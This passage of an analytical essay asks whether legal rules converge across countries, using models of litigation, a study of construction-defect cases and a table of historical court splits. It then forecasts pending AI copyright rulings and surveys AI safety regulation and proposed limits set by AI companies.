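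Small owners have gained much less. A book could qualify for the Anthropic settlement only if it had been registered with the US Copyright Office in time, which helps explain why only about 480,000 works qualified although Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files. A German novelist who had never registered a book there got nothing from the settlement, even if Anthropic had downloaded a pirated copy of their work.

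Opt-outs are meant to give European copyright owners bargaining power. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles freely accessible implicitly agree to let chatbots reuse them. But Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's opinion depends on publishers being able to bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can. A site funded by advertising, such as Like Company's, has little to offer that Google cannot get elsewhere.

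The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, warned in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, without solving the problems of creators' consent and fair share of the revenue. If only the largest developers can afford licences, the same few companies may pay the same few publishers in every country, while the outcome for smaller developers and authors without licensing deals still depends on which court hears their case.

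## Do legal rules converge on average? Measurements and explanations

No one will know for years whether the split over AI training will end. Older disputes are a poor guide to the odds because people remember the unusual ones. Some scholars have argued from how judges and litigants behave that rules in different places should converge, or that they should stay apart. Others have counted ordinary cases, mostly on subjects more mundane than AI.

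### The presumption of similar results

Two German comparative lawyers, Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz, argued in their textbook *An Introduction to Comparative Law* (1992) that legal systems describe the same problem in different terms but usually solve it with much the same practical result. They concluded that a lawyer comparing two systems should presume similar results. If a foreign system seems to have no answer to a problem, the lawyer should check whether the question relied on concepts that only the home system uses.

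According to Michaels, this presumption has perhaps drawn more criticism than any other statement in the history of comparative law. One objection is that researchers should try to disprove a hypothesis, not keep looking until they find support for it. Michaels keeps the presumption but narrows it. Two institutions can solve the same problem and still differ in everything else they do. For example, tort law (liability for wrongs outside a contract) and insurance can both compensate accident victims, but they may not deter carelessness equally. Similarly, the American compulsory licence of 1909 for piano rolls got composers paid, as an exclusive right would have, but only an exclusive right would have let them refuse a second manufacturer.

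The presumption fits software patents in Europe, where the British and European offices refused much the same inventions under different tests. It also fits the courts' nearly unanimous refusal to accept DABUS as an inventor. It fails for the blood test that detects fetal DNA, because American judges struck down the patent while English and Australian judges upheld the corresponding patents. Some comparative lawyers apply the presumption only to countries at a similar stage of development and to areas of law that are relatively free of value judgements. With those limits, the split over embryonic stem cells would not count against the presumption, but the split over the blood test still would.

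### Legrand's objection

Legrand (1996), in *European Legal Systems Are Not Converging*, argued that the optimists were wrong to focus on rules and institutions. He conceded that they might be right if nothing else counted, since European countries shared more and more of both. But he considered rules "brittle" and superficial. In his view, the *mentalité* of a legal community is what matters, meaning the habits of thought through which its members understand law. Even the way lawyers name cases reflects it. English lawyers use the names of the parties because they see a court as settling a quarrel between real people, while French lawyers use the court and the date because they see a judgment as a statement by an organ of the state.

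Legrand thought the deepest divide was between the common law, which began in England, and the civil law of continental Europe. English lawyers reason by analogy from one set of facts to another, while continental lawyers reason from a system of concepts. He believed this difference could not be reduced, and concluded that the legal systems "will not be converging", whatever common rules the EU enacts.

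Some of the technology cases support his view. The UK Supreme Court adopted the European Patent Office's reading of "invention" but kept the English test for obviousness. The Munich judges had to explain American fair use at length before they could apply it to Suno. The text of China's data protection statute resembles Europe's, but the statute hardly restrains the state, although that probably has more to do with who holds power in China than with how its lawyers reason.

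But many of the splits are between common-law countries. The United States and Canada disagreed about the Harvard mouse, and the United States and Australia disagreed about programs on a chip and later about cDNA. Courts in London, Munich, Tokyo and Washington, however, agreed about DABUS. Legrand could reply that judges who reach the same result may still think differently about law. That is true, but then his theory cannot predict whether a company will win in one country and lose in another.

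Some scholars accept the cultural contrast but draw the opposite conclusion. *Romantic Common Law, Enlightened Civil Law* argues that the EU may achieve legal uniformity because traits missing from a country's legal culture are often present in other areas of national life.

More recent evidence suggests that legal tradition matters less in new fields. In *Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?*, Bradford, Chang and colleagues (2021) compared property and antitrust law across many countries. Countries that share a legal tradition tended to have similar property law, but a shared tradition only weakly predicted similarity in antitrust law, which is much younger. If this pattern holds more widely, Legrand's divide should be weakest where courts face a new technology.

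### Do lawsuits weed out bad rules?

Economists have mostly asked whether judge-made law becomes efficient, meaning that it produces the largest total gain for the people it affects. If it did, and if the same rule were efficient everywhere, courts would arrive at the same rule without reading each other's judgments. Richard Posner, a law professor, argued in 1973 that judges have their own reasons to prefer efficient rules. In 1977, Paul Rubin and George Priest proposed mechanisms that would make the law efficient even if judges did not care about efficiency.

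*Judge Made Law* (Rubin 1998) summarises two explanations, Rubin's own and Priest's. Rubin argues that most disputes settle, and only those that go to court can change the law. Suppose a liability rule will cost a large builder $1 million over the next few years and benefit its customers by only $600,000. A customer sues for $50,000. If only that sum were at stake, both sides would save legal fees by settling. But settling with one customer leaves the rule in place, so the builder has a reason to fight this case and later ones until a judge changes the rule. Priest's simpler explanation is that inefficient rules cause bigger losses, so people have more to fight over and go to trial more often. In both accounts, judges hear challenges to inefficient rules more often than to efficient ones, and so have more chances to overturn them.

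A simple model can illustrate how much agreement this would produce. Neither Rubin nor Priest used this model or its numbers, which are only illustrative. It has 400 jurisdictions, each with either a good rule or a bad one. In any year, someone challenges a bad rule with probability *a* = 0.3 and a good rule with probability *b* = 0.1. The judge then picks one of the two rules by tossing a coin.

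In the long run, the share of jurisdictions with the good rule is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 75 per cent here. If 300 jurisdictions have the good rule and 100 have the bad one, litigants challenge the rule in 30 jurisdictions from each group every year. Half of those challenged switch, so 15 jurisdictions move in each direction and the totals stay the same.

Two independent jurisdictions agree if both have the good rule (0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625) or both have the bad one (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625). They therefore agree 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if coin tosses decided the rules. Even when litigants challenge the bad rule three times as often as the good one, agreement rises by only 12.5 percentage points. To reach 90 per cent agreement, they would have to challenge the bad rule about 18 times as often.

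Agreement does not last in this model either. Two jurisdictions that both have the good rule have a 9.5 per cent chance of splitting the following year. An open split has an 18.5 per cent chance of closing each year, so about four in five would close within eight years. Splits among American appeals courts last far longer, since most of those that Beim and Rader studied never closed.

If challenges to both rules were ten times rarer, the long-run share would still be 75 per cent, but getting halfway there would take about 34 years instead of three. High courts seldom get the same question about a technology twice. The Supreme Court of Canada, for example, ruled on the Harvard mouse in 2002 and has not had to decide again whether an animal can be patented.

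The least realistic assumption is that judges decide by coin toss. If litigants challenged both rules equally often but judges chose the good one 80 per cent of the time, two jurisdictions would agree 68 per cent of the time. In this example, judges' ability to recognise the better argument increases agreement more than the threefold difference in lawsuits does.

Rubin also describes critics' objections to the theory. William Landes and Posner pointed out in 1979 that a failed challenge can strengthen a bad precedent, which discourages the next litigant from challenging it. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1982 that litigation favours whichever side can organise and pay for it most easily, whether or not the rule that side wants is efficient. Rubin came to accept that the models had failed to explain why judge-made law would be efficient, "perhaps because the law is not so efficient" as Posner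 had thought.

*Aerotel* is the technology case that best fits the original theory. Applicants kept challenging the British test for software patents until one of them reached the UK Supreme Court and won. By the same theory, the American rule on diagnostic tests should also have been overturned, since companies have challenged it repeatedly. It has survived because US Supreme Court precedent binds the judges who hear those challenges, and the Supreme Court, the only court that can change the rule, has declined to take the cases.

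Encryption exposes a different weakness, which is that the filter works only if courts issue judgments. The American government ended its phone cases before an appeals court could choose a rule. Hirshleifer's point helps explain the piano-roll case, in which the Aeolian Company financed White-Smith's appeal. But White-Smith still lost, and composers had to wait for Congress to act.

### 461 disputes over defective buildings

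In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010), Niblett, Posner and Shleifer directly tested the efficiency theory, which was Posner's own idea, by following one rule through the American state courts from 1970 to 2005.

The economic loss rule bars people from suing in tort when they have lost only money. If a builder installs windows carelessly and they let in rain, the owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of refitting them, but can sue in tort if the rain ruins the owner's furniture. The modern rule comes from a 1965 California case about a truck with bad brakes. The truck overturned, nobody was hurt, and the court held that the buyer could recover the repair costs and lost profits only under the warranty. The economic argument for the rule is that buyers and builders can decide in advance who bears such losses, and probably understand their business better than a judge does. Posner relied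 on this argument as a judge in 1990, when he called tort law a "superfluous and inapt tool" for commercial disputes.

In a working paper of the same title, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2008) explained that they chose construction because it is an old industry that works in much the same way in every state, so neither new technology nor local conditions should have changed the best rule. Each state's highest court also has the last word on its own law on such questions, which makes American states more like separate countries than the federal appeals courts are, although state judges share a language and legal training.

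The researchers searched a legal database for construction appeals that mentioned economic loss, and removed the irrelevant ones from the 1,171 results. When one judgment decided claims against several defendants, they counted each claim as a separate dispute, which left 461 disputes. They read every judgment and recorded the state, the date, the kinds of parties, whether the parties had a written contract, and the main exception to the rule, if the court applied one.

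The researchers sorted the exceptions into "generally recognized" ones, such as fraud or damage to other property, which courts nearly everywhere accept, and "idiosyncratic" ones, which other courts have rejected. In Colorado, for example, builders owe homeowners a duty of care whatever the contract says, but in neighbouring Utah they do not. For every dispute in the idiosyncratic group, the researchers identified a similar one in which a court had applied the rule.

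| What the court did | Disputes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the economic loss rule | 290 | 63% |
| Applied a generally recognized exception | 114 | 25% |
| Applied an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% |

Courts used fewer exceptions through the 1970s and 1980s, and by the mid-1990s idiosyncratic ones appeared in only about a tenth of disputes. Then both idiosyncratic and generally recognized exceptions became more common again. Convergence on the efficient rule would have meant a lasting decline in all exceptions if that rule has none, or in only the idiosyncratic ones if it includes those generally recognized. Niblett and colleagues remark that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have reported that the law had converged.

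California's courts allowed exceptions in 53 per cent of disputes and New York's in 16 per cent, but the share was falling in California, rising in New York and rising steeply in Florida.

None of the obvious explanations for the differences between states worked. They had nothing to do with region, economic growth, how a state chose its judges, or the judges' politics. Some other things did make a difference:

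- **Claims.** As courts closed off negligence suits, plaintiffs alleged fraud or misrepresentation instead. This accounts for some of the later rise in recognized exceptions but not in idiosyncratic ones, which courts mostly took from a stock that other courts had already considered and rejected.
- **Contracts.** Courts applied idiosyncratic exceptions in 15 per cent of disputes without a written contract between the parties and 9 per cent of disputes with one.
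- **Economic power.** Courts applied them in 18 per cent of disputes between a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, and a strong defendant, but in only 7 per cent when both sides were strong. Sympathy is the natural explanation. However, the figure was also 18 per cent when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, though there were only 34 such disputes.
- **Experience.** States that heard more of these cases used idiosyncratic exceptions less, and a state's first ten decisions were more likely to contain one than its later decisions.

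The US Supreme Court endorsed the rule in 1986 in a case about ships' turbines, but state courts were free to follow or ignore the decision. State courts that cited it ruled against the plaintiff more often than those that did not (76 per cent against 63), though judges may simply have cited it when it suited them. Convergence did not speed up after 1986, so the decision apparently had little effect.

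The search missed older judgments that never used the words "economic loss". Plaintiffs probably won those more often, so the early decline in exceptions may have been steeper than it appears. The later rise in idiosyncratic exceptions rests on few cases and is only marginally significant. The evidence for that rise is stronger when the count includes disputes in which a court accepted such an exception but found that it did not fit the facts.

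The states mostly agreed; in 88 per cent of disputes, courts applied either the rule or an exception that nearly everyone accepts. But the states did not converge over time. This is discouraging for international splits, because judges ruling on a technology rarely have conditions as favourable as 35 years of similar disputes about similar buildings.

### Overruling and distinguishing

Two economic models help explain why the rule never settled. In both, judges have their own preferences, and changing the law burdens them in some way, such as by requiring effort.

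In *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), Gennaioli and Shleifer studied judges who can replace an old rule with a new one. A judge with strong views has more reason to make the effort to replace a rule than a moderate who can live with it, so the law tends to swing between the preferences of committed judges. Gennaioli and Shleifer found that it rarely settles on the efficient rule.

The law is more likely to improve when judges distinguish a precedent, which means leaving it in place but holding that a new fact makes the present case different. Suppose a court has ruled that builders never pay for leaking windows. A later judge who sympathises with homeowners adds that builders do pay if they hid the leak. Another judge, who sympathises with builders, adds that they do not pay if the owner could easily have seen it. Both judges were biased, but the rule now depends on two relevant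 facts. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) concludes that such gradual change improves the law on average, because judges with different views correct and refine one another's work.

That benefit depends on the judges adding to the same body of precedent. When courts in two countries each refine their own precedents, both sets of rules can become more precise while moving further apart. Niblett and colleagues think something like this happened among the states. They give judges' habit of distinguishing earlier cases as the key reason the law did not converge.

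American law on software patents seems to fit the overruling model. It moved from the permissive rule in *State Street* to the strict rule in *Alice* in 16 years, while Congress left the wording of section 101 unchanged. But software also changed a great deal in those years, so shifting preferences among judges may not be the whole explanation. The British change of 2026 fits the model less well, because the justices replaced *Aerotel* to join an existing consensus, and a treaty gave them a reason to do so.

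In the AI training cases, judges have mostly drawn distinctions. American judges have distinguished training on books from keeping pirated copies, and generative AI from search engines. These distinctions have made American law more detailed but no closer to the law in Munich, where judges distinguished analysing a song from retaining it.

### Who learns from whom

Courts that decide independently, as in the coin-toss model, agree only by chance or because they respond to the same pressures. Real judges can also copy one another, and copying can lead them to agree on a bad rule as easily as on a good one.

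Courts do not cite one another much, even when it would be easy, as *Twelve sisters* found for American appeals courts. *Language, Legal Origins, and Culture before the Courts* (Gelter and Siems, 2013) searched several years of decisions by the highest courts of ten European countries and found 1,430 citations to the other courts in the group. Austrian judges often cited German ones, and Irish judges English ones. Being able to read the other court's language mattered more than sharing its legal tradition.

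Legislators and textbook writers borrow in a similar pattern. *Contemporary Legal Transplants* (Spamann 2009) traced the foreign sources behind company law in smaller countries and found that ideas still flow mainly from a few large countries to others in the same legal family. New Zealand's patent statute, for example, defines an inventor in the same words as Britain's. Data protection is a large exception, since common law countries such as India and Kenya borrowed from an EU regulation. A large market can apparently outweigh legal family, which is consistent with the Brussels Effect.

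Courts might agree on purpose so that they can stand up to their governments, according to Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli scholar of international law. In *Reclaiming Democracy* (2008), he argued that national courts had long deferred to their governments in foreign affairs, partly because a court that resisted alone could put its country at a disadvantage. For instance, a court that blocks a polluting project may send the investor to a neighboring country. If courts in several countries read the law the same way, the investor has nowhere better to go, and each court can oppose its government more safely. Benvenisti saw judges citing one another for this purpose in cases on counterterrorism, asylum, and the environment in developing countries.

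The Indian privacy ruling of 2017 fits Benvenisti's argument well, since the judges drew on foreign cases when they ruled against their own government. The argument should also apply to encryption, where judges in several countries have faced similar demands from security services, but a government that can withdraw its demand can prevent judges from forming a common position. Judges in patent cases seldom need protection from their government, so the argument does little to explain why they agreed on DABUS or disagreed about genes.

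AI training has the structure he described, because a developer can move the copying to whichever country permits it. A court that requires permission therefore risks driving the copying abroad without getting authors paid. In the Suno case, the Munich judges dealt with that risk without help from any other court by deciding that the copying in the United States had broken American law.

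## What the record allows one to forecast about AI governance

A German court has found that an American company's AI training broke American law, while two American judges have found other companies' training lawful. One way to guess how long such a split will last is to see how long earlier ones took to close. Eighteen of those have clear enough dates for a rough calculation.

A split begins when a second court gives an answer incompatible with the first. It ends when the answers become compatible or the question stops mattering, and splits still open are measured up to 5 December 2026. American courts never ruled on mice, stem cells or AI images, so an American agency's decision is used instead. A treaty counts as a link between two courts only if both were interpreting it, which rules out TRIPS. The AI training cases are excluded because they are the ones to be forecast.

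| Split | Opened | Closed | Years | Link | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano rolls, Germany and others | 1888 | 1908 | 19.9 | Common text | Treaty |
| Software patents, US and Europe | 1972 | Open | 54.0 | None | Lasts |
| Programs on chips, US and Australia | 1983 | 1984 | 0.5 | None | Legislation |
| Originality of programs, US and Germany | 1985 | 1993 | 8.1 | None | Legislation |
| Encryption source code, California and Ohio | 1998 | 2000 | 1.5 | Common final court | Bypassed |
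| Nazi memorabilia, France and US | 2001 | 2006 | 4.2 | None | Bypassed |
| Mouse patents, US and Canada | 2002 | Open | 24.0 | None | Lasts |
| Software patents, UK and EPO | 2006 | 2026 | 19.3 | Common text | One court adopts the other's view |
| Embryonic stem cells, US and Europe | 2008 | Open | 18.0 | None | Lasts |
| Isolated genes, US and Europe | 2013 | Open | 13.5 | None | Lasts |
| Isolated genes, US and Australia | 2014 | 2015 | 1.1 | None | Higher court in one country |
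| Who may challenge surveillance, EU and US | 2015 | Open | 11.2 | None | Lasts |
| Locked iPhones, California and New York | 2016 | 2016 | 0.1 | Common final court | Bypassed |
| Privacy removals from search, EU and Japan | 2017 | Open | 9.9 | None | Lasts |
| Worldwide removal orders, Canada and US | 2017 | Open | 9.1 | None | Lasts |
| Fetal DNA tests, US and England | 2017 | Open | 9.0 | None | Lasts |
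| AI as inventor, England and Australia | 2021 | 2022 | 0.7 | None | Higher court in one country |
| Copyright in prompted images, China and US | 2023 | Open | 3.0 | None | Lasts |

The yearly closing rate, *r*, is the number of closings divided by the total years observed. If that rate stays constant, the probability that a split closes within the next five years is 1 − exp(−5*r*).

| Link | Splits | Closed | Years observed | *r* | Five-year chance | 95% range |
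|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 5 | 166.3 | 0.030 | 14% | 5–30% |
| Common text | 2 | 2 | 39.2 | 0.051 | 23% | 3–60% |
| Common final court | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | Over 99% | 53–100% |

The first two ranges overlap too much to show whether a shared treaty helps. The last row is useless as a forecast. The Supreme Court decided neither of its two splits, which ended because the American government changed its rules or dropped its demands. Beim and Rader's much larger sample is a better guide, and in that sample the Supreme Court resolved only a third of the splits between American appeals courts.

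A constant rate is also a poor assumption for courts with no link. Three of the five splits that closed did so within 14 months. The closing rate is 0.12 a year during the first two years of a split and 0.014 a year after that. At those rates, a new split has about a 25 per cent chance of closing within five years, while one that has already lasted two years has about a 7 per cent chance of closing in the next five. The pattern makes sense because a recent ruling from a lower court can still fall on appeal, as the Australian ruling on DABUS did, while an old ruling from a supreme court usually stands. The two splits under a shared treaty, however, each took nearly 20 years to close.

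The result depends less on how the splits are dated than on which ones are counted. If the American and European disagreement over software patents is dated from *State Street* in 1998, the 14 per cent figure rises to 16. If five more splits ended as quickly as the DABUS one but nobody wrote about them, it rises to about 25 per cent. The ranges in the table do not account for such missing cases.

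The split between Germany and the United States over AI training is new and involves only trial courts, so 25 per cent is a better starting point than 14 per cent for the chance that it ends by the end of 2031. Most of that chance comes from the possibility that an appeal court in one country will overturn a trial court's ruling there.

### Pending cases

The next rulings are easier to forecast than the outcome of the whole split, because each has a known court, question and rough date. These estimates are judgements informed by the figures, not calculations.

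| Question | Counts as yes if | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Like Company*, chatbot answers | The CJEU rules that an answer can infringe if it recognisably reuses an article's wording | 31 December 2027 | 80% |
| *Like Company*, training | The CJEU declines to answer both questions about training | 31 December 2027 | 70% |
| *Getty v. Stability* | The Court of Appeal reverses the ruling that the model is not an infringing copy | 31 December 2027 | 30% |
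| US Supreme Court | The justices agree to hear a case on whether copying to train AI is fair use | 30 June 2028 | 15% |
| US Supreme Court, longer run | The same | 31 December 2031 | 45% |

Journalists often write that the CJEU follows its Advocates General in 80 per cent of cases. In Out-Law's *How often does the ECJ follow Advocates General?*, the editor admitted to having used that figure for years and found no original source for it. It is also hard to define "follows". Arrebola and Mauricio (2016) asked whether the word applies when the court reaches the same result for different reasons, or when the law allowed only one answer.

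The best-known measured figure is that the court was 67 per cent more likely to annul an EU act if the Advocate General advised it to. *Creating reliable econometric models of the CJEU case law*, by Arrebola, Mauricio and Jimenez, defends this finding of theirs, which is based on 20 years of lawsuits asking the court to annul EU acts. The figure is not the share of opinions that the court follows, and in a model of this kind it normally means percentage points. If the court annulled 82 per cent of acts when the advice was to annul and 15 per cent when it was not, the gap would be 67 points, and the court would have followed the advice more than 80 per cent of the time. So the folklore figure may be about right for annulment cases, though Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar, disputed the study's method.

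*Like Company* is a preliminary reference, not an annulment case. *Political Influence and Judicial Authority in the EU*, by Vallbé and Moreno Castro, covers 5,333 questions that national courts referred to the Court of Justice. When the Advocate General and at least one member state took the same position, the Court very rarely departed from it. When they differed, it tended to follow the Advocate General. The abstract gives no overall rate.

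The estimate should be lower for two reasons. First, the court decides cases without an opinion when they raise no new point of law, roughly 30 per cent of the time according to the European Parliament, so opinions are concentrated in the harder cases. Second, copyright may be even less predictable. Favale, Kretschmer and Torremans tested the complaint that the court had failed to develop coherent copyright case law, and their findings confirmed it.

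A May 2026 ruling on the same press publishers' right, in a dispute between Meta and Italy's communications regulator, is evidence on the other side. According to *Italian transposition of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law* (Rosati, 2026), the court's Grand Chamber substantially endorsed the opinion of Maciej Szpunar, who is also the Advocate General in *Like Company*. His advice on chatbot answers is also moderate, since it protects wording but leaves facts free to use.

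In his criticism of the opinion, Schrepel counted 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source. The judges might therefore accept the legal test but drop much of the economics, which would still count as a yes. The forecast on training is less certain because at least one judge showed interest in the subject. At the hearing in March, Judge Spineanu-Matei asked whether Google acknowledged a risk of memorisation, and its lawyer conceded that nobody could rule it out completely, Hong reported for Courthouse News. Hong expected a judgment several months after the opinion, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* listed the case as under deliberation from 3 November, so the end of 2027 leaves plenty of time for a ruling.

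The Italian ruling also affects how legislators could settle the dispute over training. The court held that a member state may not replace the publishers' exclusive right with a mere right to payment. Rosati concludes that proposals to let developers train without consent if they pay compensation have no legal foundation. If that is correct, a national parliament in the EU cannot adopt a compulsory licence like the one that ended the fight over piano rolls or the one proposed in India. The EU legislature would have to change the directive.

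In *Getty*, the argument for reversal rests on the wording of the British statute, which asks whether making the imported article in Britain would have infringed copyright. *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*, from Chambers, reports that the trial judge accepted that the Court of Appeal might reach a different conclusion, and Tobitt (2025) quotes a description of the point as having "potentially far-reaching ramifications". But the grant of permission to appeal is weak evidence that Getty will win, because English judges can grant it for any appeal with a real prospect of success. A settlement would count as no reversal, and Getty is evidently willing to deal with AI developers, since it signed an agreement in June 2026 for OpenAI to display Getty's images (Gould, 2026).

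The US Supreme Court could soon get its first chance to consider fair use in AI training. Ross has 90 days from the Third Circuit's ruling of 29 September to ask for review, so its deadline is 28 December 2026 unless it seeks a rehearing or an extension. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) notes that the music industry's trade bodies supported Thomson Reuters in that appeal. Many others would urge the justices to take the case. The Court may still decline, because the case is about a search engine and no other appeals court has disagreed yet.

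A better candidate for Supreme Court review is the litigation that authors and newspapers have brought against OpenAI. *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the music industry filed a brief there in November because its own lawsuits depend on the same question. The litigation still has to pass through an appeals court, and a second appeals court probably has to disagree with the first, before review becomes likely. Settlements like Anthropic's could remove the best cases before then.

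### Who makes the safety rules

Szpunar wrote in his opinion that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences. Rules on the risk that an advanced model could help someone build a weapon, or escape its developer's control, come mostly from legislatures, regulators and AI companies. Courts will still matter, but they will usually rule later and on narrower points, such as whether an agency had the power to impose a fine.

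The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed statute. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces these duties itself, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and companies that object sue in the EU courts in Luxembourg. National courts therefore have little opportunity to disagree about these duties.

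Splits are more likely over "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because national authorities supervise them. But the duties on these systems have not started. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their main start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Legislators could postpone the high-risk duties again, so the chance that the December 2027 duties start on time is perhaps 70 per cent.

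The United States had no general federal AI statute at the end of 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July against a ban on state AI laws, but in December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws. California's statute on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report critical incidents. New York's governor signed a similar statute in December 2025 after negotiating changes to bring it closer to California's. The two legislatures reached nearly the same rules within three months, without a court or a treaty. Unlike separate countries, the states and the federal government share a final court, which could rule on the state laws if the Justice Department sues. Congress can also override the states at any time.

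China regulates AI through a series of rules on specific issues. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow content rules, and many must file their models with the authorities before release. Labels on AI-generated content became compulsory in September 2025. Regulators handle most AI governance, and Chinese courts have so far addressed copyright more than safety.

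The Council of Europe's convention on AI comes closest to a common text. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. The parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they may choose their own measures for private companies and need not apply it to national security. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect and did not have them by the end of 2025. No court is assigned to interpret it. Its wording is general, closer to the TRIPS article on "all fields of technology" than to the one that named object code, so two countries could both comply while doing very different things.

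The rates at which court splits closed are a poor guide to AI governance, because they count disagreements between judges, while a legislature can act whenever it has the votes. The importance of specific wording does seem to carry over. Such wording settled the question of computer code, and the EU and California both define their most closely regulated models partly by the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can calculate. California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, but the difference is easy to see.

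### The Brussels Effect in AI

In 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of it would probably spread beyond Europe, though only for particular products. They looked closely at when in development a company would have to make a separate European version. A chatbot can display a warning only to European users at almost no cost. But if the law dictates how a developer trains or tests the model, a second version means repeating some of the most expensive work, so the developer will probably comply once and sell the same model everywhere. They also expected foreign legislatures to borrow from the Act, as they had from the GDPR.

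Some later evidence supports them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. When a company evaluates a model for the EU, it is evaluating the same model that Americans use. South Korea's AI statute, in force since January 2026, also singles out high-impact systems and very large models.

South Korea's AI fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), and Japan's 2025 AI statute has no penalties for companies. Canada's AI bill died in January 2025. Meta refused to sign the European AI code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies have also found it easy to divide the market by withholding products. Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU in 2024 because of regulatory uncertainty, and Apple later withdrew an encryption setting from Britain.

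The delay of the high-risk rules weakens the case further, at least for now. Companies cannot extend duties to Brazil that they do not yet have in Belgium, and Brazilian legislators who want to copy the Act cannot yet learn from how those duties work in practice. The effect seems real for the testing of large models and weak or untested in other areas. Even for testing, the effect is hard to separate from the companies' own plans, since several had published safety frameworks before the European code existed.

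The theory also has a gap when applied to advanced AI. The EU's power comes from its consumers, but a model that a California company uses only for its own research reaches no consumers. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. California's statute requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, so for those risks the law where the developer works may matter more than the law of the largest market.

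### What could break the pattern

Courts have usually had time to catch up with a technology. A pianola roll from 1908, for example, worked much like one from 1899. AI models change faster. According to the CJEU, *Like Company* concerns answers that Google's chatbot gave between June 2023 and May 2024, and Google has replaced the underlying models several times since. Rulings about a statute last longer than rulings that depend on evidence about a particular model. A rule about answers that recognisably reuse an article's wording applies to any later chatbot, but a finding that one version of Stable Diffusion stored no photographs may not hold for the next. Slow rulings are a bigger problem in safety cases, because an order to fix a dangerous model helps little if it arrives after the harm.

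Security interests could keep other questions away from judges. Governments ended most of the encryption disputes before a final ruling, and parts of the argument over Britain's notices to Apple took place in secret. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a government orders a developer to hand over a model's weights or delay a release, the developer may prefer to negotiate quietly, and outsiders will then not be able to tell whether two countries' rules conflict.

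Developers can also avoid a country's rules by moving the regulated act abroad. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes from *Getty* that AI companies can train outside Britain, beyond the reach of British copyright law. That makes strict rules on training hard for one country to maintain and gives neighbouring countries a reason to stay lenient. Rules on selling a finished model are harder to escape, because a company that wants British customers must offer a product in Britain, and a regulator can test it wherever the training took place. Countries will therefore probably keep control over outputs and releases for longer than over training, unless several countries with large data centres agree on common rules.

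### Limits proposed by the companies

On 30 November 2026, two leading developers suggested another route. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

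If several companies adopted the same limit, outcomes could converge across countries without any change in the law. This could happen quickly because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they don't need a legislature's approval to limit themselves. The closest precedent is Yahoo's worldwide ban on Nazi auctions, which achieved more than six years of litigation. But Yahoo gave up little money, whereas an AI developer that delays training may lose customers to one that does not. The measures taken so far are also small. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic's training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

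Any shared limit needs a definition, and OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate and published his company's figures, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A developer could stay within the limit while making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The numerical limit would then have the same fault as a vaguely worded treaty, because developers could comply with it while defeating its purpose.

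An agreement would not necessarily keep the matter out of court either. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products is an obvious target for a lawsuit by a customer or a smaller developer. A European authority would apply its own competition rules and might reach a different conclusion. Governments could prevent that by writing the limit into law or exempting it from competition rules, but they would first have to agree that they wanted the limit. There is probably about a 10 per cent chance that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will publish a joint commitment to one numerical limit by the end of 2027.
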